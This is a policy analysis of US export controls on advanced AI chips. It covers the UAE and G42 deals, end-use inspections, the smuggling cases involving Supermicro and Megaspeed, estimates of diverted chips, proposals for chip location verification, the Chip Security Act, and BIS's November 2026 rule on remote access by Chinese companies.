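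The order puts nearly all obligations on the sellers. They must comply with export controls and restrictions on who may use the technology, and their package must include measures to protect the AI systems. Buyers face no general standard like FedRAMP High and no duty to report their chips or customers, although a licence or a separate agreement could add such terms. Under the program, buyers are mainly expected to build on American technology instead of Chinese technology.

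In Winter-Levy's terms, the program is closer to diffusion than to leverage. It might still improve security, since a data center that an American company designs and operates may be harder to misuse than one a customer assembles alone. It might also help keep countries in the American camp after Chinese chips improve, because replacing a whole system costs more than replacing its chips. But the program gives inspectors little to check when a buyer has made no security commitments.

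### General rules and negotiated deals

The law under which BIS operates calls for export rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", according to the Framework's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). On paper the Framework was fairly transparent. A company in Poland or India could look up its allowance for each quarter and the standard it had to meet, although critics had good reason to complain about the complexity of the 41 pages of dense regulations. The Framework was less predictable, because BIS had set no allowances for the years after 2027, and a new administration abandoned the system within four months.

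A deal can be clearer for the company that gets it (G42, for example, knows it is on the list) but less clear for the next applicant. A data center company in Abu Dhabi can learn how quickly the Secretary of Commerce must answer its request but not how secure its buildings have to be.

Negotiators can also ask for terms that would be hard to write into a general rule, such as a company's break with Huawei or investment in American data centers. The Framework offered more than 100 countries nearly the same terms, and many of them objected together. Bargaining with one government at a time avoids that collective protest. A short list of recipients in one country is also easier to monitor than validated companies across much of the world, which the Framework would have required BIS to supervise.

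The disadvantage is that AI security has to compete with everything else being negotiated. If an official can trade a stricter inspection clause for a larger investment or help in a war, the security terms may weaken with each round. Each concession also gives the next buyer a reason to demand the same. Saudi Arabia can reasonably ask why its companies still need licences when G42 does not. Steptoe warned in 2025 that separate deals could leave a patchwork of rules that makes it easier to divert chips to China, and that buyers such as the EU might develop their own AI industries to avoid bargaining.

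Outsiders also know much less about the deals than they did about the Framework.

| Arrangement | Commitments or terms that are public | Terms that are missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|
| G42's promises in 2024 | The sale of Chinese stakes and removal of Huawei equipment, mostly from press reports | The details of its security measures and how anyone would verify them |
| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | General promises on investment and protection of technology | The full text, including any penalties |
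| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | The number of chips and the existence of security and reporting conditions | The conditions themselves |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | The list of recipients, the procedure for joining it and G42's expiry date | The security standard for approval and the meaning of "become U.S. companies" |
| UAE licence requirement, November 2026 | The requirement and the exception for preapproved entities | The conditions in any individual licence |

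There are legitimate reasons to keep some of this secret. A published description of a data center's defenses would help an attacker, and companies do not want competitors to see their contracts. But BIS published a general security standard in the Framework without revealing how any particular site was protected, and it could do the same for the UAE. Without such a standard, an outside observer cannot tell whether G42 is keeping its promises or whether BIS has quietly relaxed them.

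The consequences of a breach were clearer under the Framework, at least in writing. A validated company had to notify BIS if it stopped meeting any requirement, and it could lose its status if it refused to cooperate with an audit. Companies could also lose their status if their government withdrew its assurances. Nobody knows whether BIS would have used these powers against a large customer.

With the deals in place, BIS can still use ordinary export law to fine violators and stop future shipments. The July rule lists no violations that would remove a company from the approved list, but G42's approval expires unless BIS acts, so officials can end its access without accusing it of cheating. Few American export approvals for AI give officials this option, and BIS will have it only once if it makes G42's approval permanent in April 2027.

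A country that is useful in other ways is harder to punish, as Pakistan's treatment after the Khan affair showed. BIS has justified the UAE's access to chips partly by citing the country's military cooperation, and an official who wanted to suspend that access after chips were diverted would also have to weigh the risk of losing that cooperation.

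## Checking that exported chips stay where they were sent

BIS can act against a buyer that breaks its terms only if somebody notices that chips are missing. Its main tool for this is the end-use check, in which an official visits the foreign company receiving a controlled item. The official may go before BIS grants the licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are still there. The Commerce Department's inspector general describes these visits as BIS's way of preventing diversion abroad (OIG, 2026).

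Between visits, officials rely on information from companies and individuals. Exporters keep sales records that BIS can demand, and some licences require buyers to report their stock. Chipmakers and server builders are supposed to screen customers for signs that they are buying for someone else, but chip companies typically lack the defense industry's long experience of exporting sensitive goods, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Employees and competitors also send tips, and CNAS wants the government to pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does.

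### Inspectors and the number of chips

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told a House committee that BIS's enforcement arm had 299 positions, $122 million and 25 officials stationed overseas in fiscal 2026. He requested 669 positions, $301 million and 65 officials overseas for fiscal 2027. The whole bureau had $235 million in fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and assessed its needs one year at a time.

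BIS made 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, a record at the time, according to WTTL's *Eztevez Asks Hill for Funds to Meet Workload*. The checks covered controlled goods of every kind. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Many of those chips never left the United States, but one company in Singapore had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by then.

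An inspector can usually detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If a tenth of the chips at a site are missing and the inspector asks to see 30, picked at random from the delivery records, the chance that all 30 are present is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. If only 1 percent are missing, the inspector needs to ask for about 300 to have a similar chance of finding a gap. A few dozen officials could therefore cover the largest buyers, as long as they choose the sample themselves and can tell a real server from a substitute.

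### Prosecutions

In the largest American case so far, federal prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, a sales executive and a contractor with diverting servers to China. They allege that the three deceived inspectors with replicas. Press reports often value the case at $2.5 billion, which is how much an intermediary company bought in 2024 and 2025, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Prosecutors specifically describe shipments worth at least $510 million as diverted to China, all within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Epoch AI interprets other passages of the indictment as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

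On 1 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer over servers worth more than $300 million that were allegedly sent to China through other countries in 2023 and 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports that Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers, of which 74 reached China.

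None of these accusations has led to a reported conviction. Cases with firmer evidence are much smaller. One plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that a company called Hao Global diverted, and the chips are believed to have reached China.

Kessler told Congress that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The settlements he listed concerned chipmaking equipment, chip-design software and car electronics, so the increase is weak evidence that BIS is catching people who smuggle AI chips.

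### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming firm, spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia hardware and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Such rentals were generally legal at the time. Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling largely because one count gives it 136,000 processors, while Nvidia's inventory of its sites found only about 86,000. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could equipment in storage or at sites the inventory left out. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

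The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after it detected suspicious activity through its own monitoring. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to the joint government statement summarized in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*. The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its public blacklist, for another 17 months.

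In November 2026 the New York Times reported that American officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of spying for China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with her and resigned on 12 November. China calls the spying claim groundless, and no court has ruled on it. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that President Trump assured Nvidia's board that Huang's return would not threaten national security, and that the board reinstated him on 23 November. Hours later BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other firms, including a unit of Alibaba. Alibaba denies that the unit diverted restricted chips.

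Officials blamed each other for the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted Megaspeed listed for months and that Commerce "had the pen", while Trump backed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* and NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Grunewald cites reports that Nvidia's top lawyer had contacted the Commerce officials handling the case before it moved to the Justice Department. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry.

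The order of events does not prove that one caused the other. BIS had added no companies to its blacklist since October 2025 (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026), so the delay was not specific to Megaspeed.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that BIS worded its listing of Megaspeed too narrowly to cover chips made in Taiwan. BIS rejects this reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. The listing's main effect is that BIS will now refuse licences for Megaspeed by default.

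Enforcement had mixed results in the Megaspeed case. Government monitors noticed the company without help from the press, and Nvidia's internal ban ended direct sales to it in June 2025. But a public penalty came only after about two years, in the middle of a scandal. By late November, the Justice Department had still not charged Megaspeed with anything.

### Malaysia's records

Megaspeed kept many of its processors in Malaysian data centers. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice to export, tranship or transit American AI chips, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025). The rule covers chips leaving the country, so it did not give officials a running count of the chips inside it.

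Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on 12 November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their operators, their locations and the number of processors they bring in, as *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports. He later limited the duty to chips under US export controls. The government expects to introduce a data center bill in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, so the duty is not yet law. Operators that only rent out space may have trouble complying, because they often don't know who is using the machines.

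If the law passes, an American official could compare Nvidia's sales to a Malaysian company with that company's declaration to its own government. Nuclear inspectors use an operator's books in the same way, and the comparison would have exposed a gap like Megaspeed's sooner. Cooperation would still depend on evidence. Johari said on 12 November that he saw no law under which to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Six days later Malaysia was investigating it, but Johari said "we cannot simply accuse" and had yet to receive evidence that tenants had re-exported chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

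### How many chips have leaked

CNAS made the first detailed estimate of how many chips were smuggled in 2024. It simulated small orders through shell companies and large ones through cloud providers acting as fronts, and based the size and number of orders on press reports where possible. The median estimate was 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

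Epoch AI's estimate of April 2026 covers everything up to the end of 2025 and converts the chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Its median is 660,000, and it gives a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations:

- Diversion: Epoch AI added up the chips in public allegations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or unproven claims, and scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody detected. The median was about 530,000.
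- Resale: it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each, and added something for buyers who bypass the market. The median was about 700,000.

The agreement between the two estimates is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on press investigations and probably count some of the same chips. The diversion figure depends mostly on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. The 282,000 in known cases would imply a total of about 350,000 if those cases were 80 percent of all smuggling, and 2.8 million if they were 10 percent. Epoch AI's middle value is about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two unproven cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000.

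Customs data give a partial check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain this way.

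C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, traced far less, identifying 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. It believes this almost certainly understates the total. At the other extreme, the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed in November 2026 that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. Tom's Hardware converts this to as many as 1.5 million processors. SemiAnalysis itself published neither a chip count nor a breakdown by model, so its claim deserves less weight than Epoch AI's.

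The detection rate also matters for deterrence. The maximum fine is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Epoch AI puts smugglers' resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times the original price. At those prices, someone who buys $10 million of chips can make $5 million to $10 million and risks a fine of up to $20 million. Even at the maximum fine, the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of having to pay is above 25 to 50 percent. Prison sentences strengthen the deterrent, but shell companies can weaken it by closing before the government collects.

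### How much leakage matters

Training a leading model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 162,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is four times that, and its low estimate is nearly twice that. The cluster would be less than 1 percent of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, so even a very small leak would be enough to train such a model if one developer received all of it.

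In practice the chips were spread among many buyers. Hao Global's 1,776 H100s would be about 1 percent of such a cluster. If all of Megaspeed's missing processors went to China, they would make up about two-thirds of such a cluster, because most were newer and faster than the H100. Missing dozens of small smugglers could therefore do less damage than missing one large cloud company. That favors sending BIS's 25 overseas officials to the biggest buyers.

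The effect on China's overall position looks more modest. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so smuggling increased its total by roughly half. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, an increase of that size is equivalent to three to five months of progress. This rough calculation assumes that computing power is what holds Chinese developers back. The leading AI companies are also buying more chips. Tom's Hardware gives a target of 1.2 million chips for a single xAI site, which would have about four times the computing power of the entire smuggled stock.

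Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad together provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Officials could learn about missing chips sooner if the chips reported their own location. In the leading proposal, a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a round trip of t milliseconds gives an upper limit on the distance:

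distance ≤ 300 × t / 2 km

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km of that server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km if the whole path is fibre. Congestion and detours add delay, so they can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

Suppose the chip is meant to be in Malaysia and the server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in Hainan. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply in under a millisecond to show that the chip was in Vietnam rather than China.

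The server also has to know which chip answered. Each chip would hold a secret key and use it to sign a fresh random number from the server, so that another computer nearby could not reply in its place. The signature is only as trustworthy as the protection of the key. A valid, fast reply shows that a particular chip was within a certain distance at that moment, but not who was using it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, illustrates this objection with a processor in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

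A chip that does not reply may be in China, or it may be broken or switched off. Somebody then has to visit to find out, so the method helps inspectors choose where to go but does not replace them.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University, is more cautious. Its three researchers expect a "feasible but non-trivial" cost and think the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. They still favor using it alongside physical inspections because it would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. They also want a single body to know where every chip should be, even after several resales, since each change of owner could otherwise leave a gap in the records.

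### Limits built into the chip

Other proposals would build usage limits into the chip. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip has an allowance that shrinks as it computes, and it needs a new authorization when the allowance runs out. A supplier could then disable a chip after delivery by withholding authorization, which would make a smuggled one much less valuable.

Nobody has a working version for this purpose yet. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but its designers meant them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would need another four years to become widespread. Chips sold before then would have no such limit.

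Rival governments would also need to trust the manufacturing. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose taking about one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of catching at least one. Buyers may object even if the technology works, because a foreign government that can stop a smuggled chip could also stop a lawful one during a dispute.

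| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use visit | Which chips are at a site that day | What happens after the inspector leaves | In use, on a small share of exports |
| Tracker in a shipment | Where the package went | Where the chips go after unpacking | In some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report |
| Signed reply with a time limit | That a known chip is within a certain distance | Who uses it, and where silent chips are | Not required; Nvidia says its processors can already gather the data |
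| Usage limit in hardware | That a chip has stayed within its authorization | Anything about chips without the feature | Still a proposal |

The entries on trackers and on Nvidia's processors come from Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

### The Chip Security Act

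Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make some form of verification compulsory, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", such as a location check or periodic audits, for advanced chips sent abroad. It would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion.

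Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an audit on a predictable date gives the owner time to prepare. The Act's text does not forbid surprise audits, so how effective audits are would depend on how Commerce writes the rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

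Congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the act in the annual defense bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. If it passes this one on the committee's timetable, the requirement need not apply until the end of 2027. The committee's text covers chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it apparently would not apply to chips already installed abroad until they change hands.

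## Controlling the use of chips from another country

A company in China can use a chip in another country over a network connection, even if the chip passes every location check. BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity was not an export, and reaffirmed that advice in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took the same view of commercial software that a foreign customer could run on an American server but could not download.

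The supercomputer rules had required licence applicants to name their remote users, but BIS had no similar leverage over a cloud company that could import chips without a licence.

In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether the phrase covered a company that rented the chips. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, but apparently they could still rent them in Malaysia or Singapore.

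### How much computing power Chinese companies rented

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The practice grew steadily after the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, according to a Financial Times article summarized in Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. TechSpot reported that a data center executive in Singapore called it "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware legally.

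ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including what its companies rent from Western clouds. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.9 million at the end of 2025 from legal imports, Chinese factories and smuggling, without rentals. The difference suggests that Chinese companies rent about 0.8 million, but the two counts come from different researchers and may cover different dates, so this figure gives little more than an order of magnitude. If it is right, rented and smuggled chips together make up slightly more than half of China's total, close to Grunewald's estimate of almost half.

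ChinaTalk also estimated the computing power China's AI companies would need for their known work, and got 2.8 million. This agrees with the first figure but only weakly supports it, because the author had already seen that figure and admitted that the second estimate involved more guessing.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent. A single contract could also be large. SemiAnalysis expected ByteDance's biggest cluster with the American cloud company Oracle, in Southeast Asia, to reach perhaps 250,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips or their equivalent by summer 2026.

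ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know the real number unless cloud companies have to tell it who their customers are. Until November 2026, no American rule clearly required foreign cloud companies to identify their customers.

### The 12 million TPP limit

BIS released its interim final rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into effect three days later. An interim final rule applies while the agency collects comments that may lead it to make changes. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

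BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center that they know gives certain companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, so they include a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

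The volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

BIS set the limit in total processing performance (TPP), so fewer chips are needed to reach it as chips get faster. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 334 of Nvidia's B200s would exceed the limit, as would 223 of the newer B300s. If ByteDance's cluster with Oracle grew as large as SemiAnalysis expected, its TPP would be more than a thousand times the limit.

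The limit is strict by BIS's earlier standards. Under the Diffusion Framework, one customer could have bought 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, but 760 H100s draw only about one megawatt before cooling.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several of its own buildings, because BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers". These are sites that share work over a network and function as a single whole, even if the link between them is purely digital.

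### What sellers and operators must check

"Knowledge" in American export rules includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show that it had no such knowledge, a chip seller must now get records of how the data center screens its customers, including whether companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If a data center refuses to provide enough information or cannot do so, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

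The checks must also go beyond the customer that signs the contract. According to Holland & Knight, BIS wants sellers to consider whether a customer from a permitted country is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one.

BIS extended the requirement to chips that have already arrived. An operator that later starts providing more than 12 million TPP to covered companies needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. This applies to anyone who possesses the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that BIS made no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies.

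Data centers that were already providing this much capacity have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

BIS exempted computing power that a data center provides only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network. The system must not generate new content, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. BIS reasons that such systems do not pose the same threat. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and ByteDance does both. Whether a customer stays within the exemption depends on what it runs on the chips, which is much harder to check than how many it has rented.

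### The licence requirement for five countries

BIS separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, regardless of who will use them. It considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

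BIS will decide these applications case by case. It will consider the effect on American security, the quality of the country's export controls and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). A company's access therefore depends partly on its government's conduct, as it did under the Diffusion Framework. However, BIS has not published a security standard or an allowance that a government could earn.

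The requirement does not apply to recipients that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Their suppliers must instead send BIS a monthly report listing every party to the transaction, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. If the reports are accurate, BIS will have a running count of chips delivered to American-owned data centers in these countries and could compare it with what inspectors find there.

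Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep expanding in Singapore while local competitors wait for licences. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* calls this a "two-tier operating environment". BIS has a security argument for the distinction, because it can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. But the exemption also benefits American cloud companies, and a local operator with a clean record might reasonably see it as protectionism.

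### One data center under the rule

Suppose the Malaysian subsidiary of an American company buys 2,000 H100s in January 2027 and rents them to a Malaysian bank and a Japanese carmaker. Later the carmaker leaves and a Chinese-owned software company takes its place.

| Month in 2027 | Event | Capacity for Chinese-owned customers | What BIS requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The chips arrive | None | No licence, but the supplier must report the sale and collect records of the operator's customer checks |
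| June | The software company rents 500 chips | 7.9 million TPP | No licence |
| September | It asks for 300 more | 12.6 million TPP | A licence before the operator provides them |

When the supplier ships the chips, it must warn the operator that a later change of use could need permission. The operator is exempt from the licence requirement for Malaysia because its parent company is American. A Malaysian-owned operator would have needed a licence in January, before any Chinese customer appeared.

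In September the operator can no longer rely on the American parent and must apply to BIS for a licence for chips that have been in the same racks since January. BIS will review the application case by case. In the meantime, the operator can offer the customer about 250 more chips without exceeding the limit. A second Chinese-owned customer could use up the same allowance, because BIS counts all covered companies' combined access.

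A different test could apply to a smaller data center. BIS now says that its 2023 licence requirement also covers chips shipped to a data center where a Chinese company remotely uses more than 50 percent of the total computing power. If the Malaysian operator had bought 900 chips, planning to rent 500 to the software company, that company would have been well under 12 million TPP but would have had 56 percent of the capacity, so the supplier would apparently have needed a licence.

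### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An operator that signs a rental contract does none of these in the ordinary sense. BIS addresses this by treating a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer.

WilmerHale questions whether the law allows BIS to impose every part of the rule. It points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to the use of chips over a network, apparently because BIS thought it needed new powers. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told Congress that physical export controls did not apply to remote access, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the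 bill, but its supporters will have to reintroduce it if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The Carnegie Endowment, however, had argued in May 2026 that BIS could already restrict foreign cloud companies by putting conditions on licences for their chips, and that BIS had probably chosen not to because it saw no imminent threat.

Both views can be right, because the rule covers different situations. BIS's legal position is strong when a Malaysian company applies for a new shipment, since BIS can refuse the licence or approve it with limits on remote use. Its position is weakest against an operator in, say, Japan that bought chips in 2025 without a licence and made no promise about its customers. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which legal prohibition the 90-day licences would exempt existing data centers from. Such an operator may still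 comply, because it will want American chips again and BIS can make them hard to get.

BIS's account of the past is harder to defend. It now says the 2023 requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to Chinese companies, and it advises anyone who violated it to report themselves. The claim conflicts with a natural reading of BIS's 2009 and 2014 advice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about earlier data centers "contestable". According to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), BIS had said in guidance less than six months before the rule that legitimate operators acting within its regulations did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice".

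BIS may have wanted to reach companies like Megaspeed. But other recipients have a new reason to distrust American terms, because BIS may later say a deal was unlawful even though its published advice seemed to allow it.

### Relying on the operator's own checks

Under the remote-access rule, a data center checks its customers, the chip seller checks the data center's paperwork, and BIS sees the records if it asks for them.

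Even an honest operator may fail to discover who controls a customer through several holding companies, or whom the customer is working for, and a dishonest operator can give the seller a false list of customers. The presumption of knowledge is useful against operators that refuse to answer, but less useful against those that lie convincingly. The seller also has a commercial reason to accept a plausible answer, although it risks penalties if it ignores warning signs.

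After delivery, the operator is usually the first to know when its customers change. BIS has few officials overseas, so it would have to learn of a breach from a tip, an audit or intelligence work. It has tried to enlist host governments' help by warning that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export system. The warning gives a government like Malaysia's a strong reason to supervise its data centers, but it could also make officials reluctant to report what they find.

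### Renting from many providers

The limit applies to each data center or linked group, so a Chinese company could rent 15,000 H100s by taking 750 from each of 20 unconnected providers. None of the providers would need a licence or have to know about the others.

This matters less for training a leading model than for other work. A leading training run needs about 162,000 H100s, which would take more than 200 such providers, and the chips would have to exchange data constantly over ordinary networks. If the customer itself connected the sites to train a single model, the sites might also count as linked data centers, though the providers would have little way of knowing. Running a finished model for users is much easier to divide, since each request can go to a different site. Small experiments and the production of training data are also much easier to divide.

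A register of each customer's total rentals across providers would close most of this gap. To build one, BIS would need providers to report their customers regularly, but the new monthly reports cover chip sales, not rentals.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centers inside the United States, because the rule does not cover chips that have not been exported. The Carnegie Endowment thinks some Chinese companies probably do this already, but that most prefer other countries because the US government has more power to collect intelligence at home. Training in Virginia would give a Chinese developer the same computing power as training in Malaysia, but American officials would have a better chance of noticing it and could cut it off with fewer diplomatic complications.

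### The case for a condition that lasts

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of controls on shipments. If it is dangerous for a Chinese developer to own 10,000 advanced chips, it makes little sense to let the same developer use as many in Malaysia. The rule also gives Washington continuing authority over chips after they leave the factory. The operator's obligation is more specific than India's promise about the CIRUS reactor and includes a number, but BIS still lacks regular inspections to enforce it.

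One argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips is that the chips stay in somebody else's building, where the supplier can switch them off, and that companies able to rent have less reason to smuggle chips or buy Huawei's. This argument would be stronger if anyone had been monitoring the rentals. Because BIS reviews applications case by case, it could compromise by allowing some rentals on condition that the operator reports them. How much the rule reduces China's computing power will therefore depend on how many licences BIS grants. The first deadline for existing services is not until February 2027.

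### Reactions in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said the government would try to ensure that legitimate businesses kept "trusted access" to AI infrastructure (CNA, *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*). She also said Singapore had difficulty getting American help with its own investigation of Megaspeed and had received little information from the server maker Supermicro. If BIS judges countries by their cooperation on enforcement, Singapore can point out that it began that investigation in February 2025 and learned of BIS's interest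 only around June.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks in Singapore, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He said most chips sold through Singapore never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Wong said his government knew "exactly" how data centers were using those chips. If so, Singapore is well placed to verify the customer checks that BIS now expects of operators. Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access.

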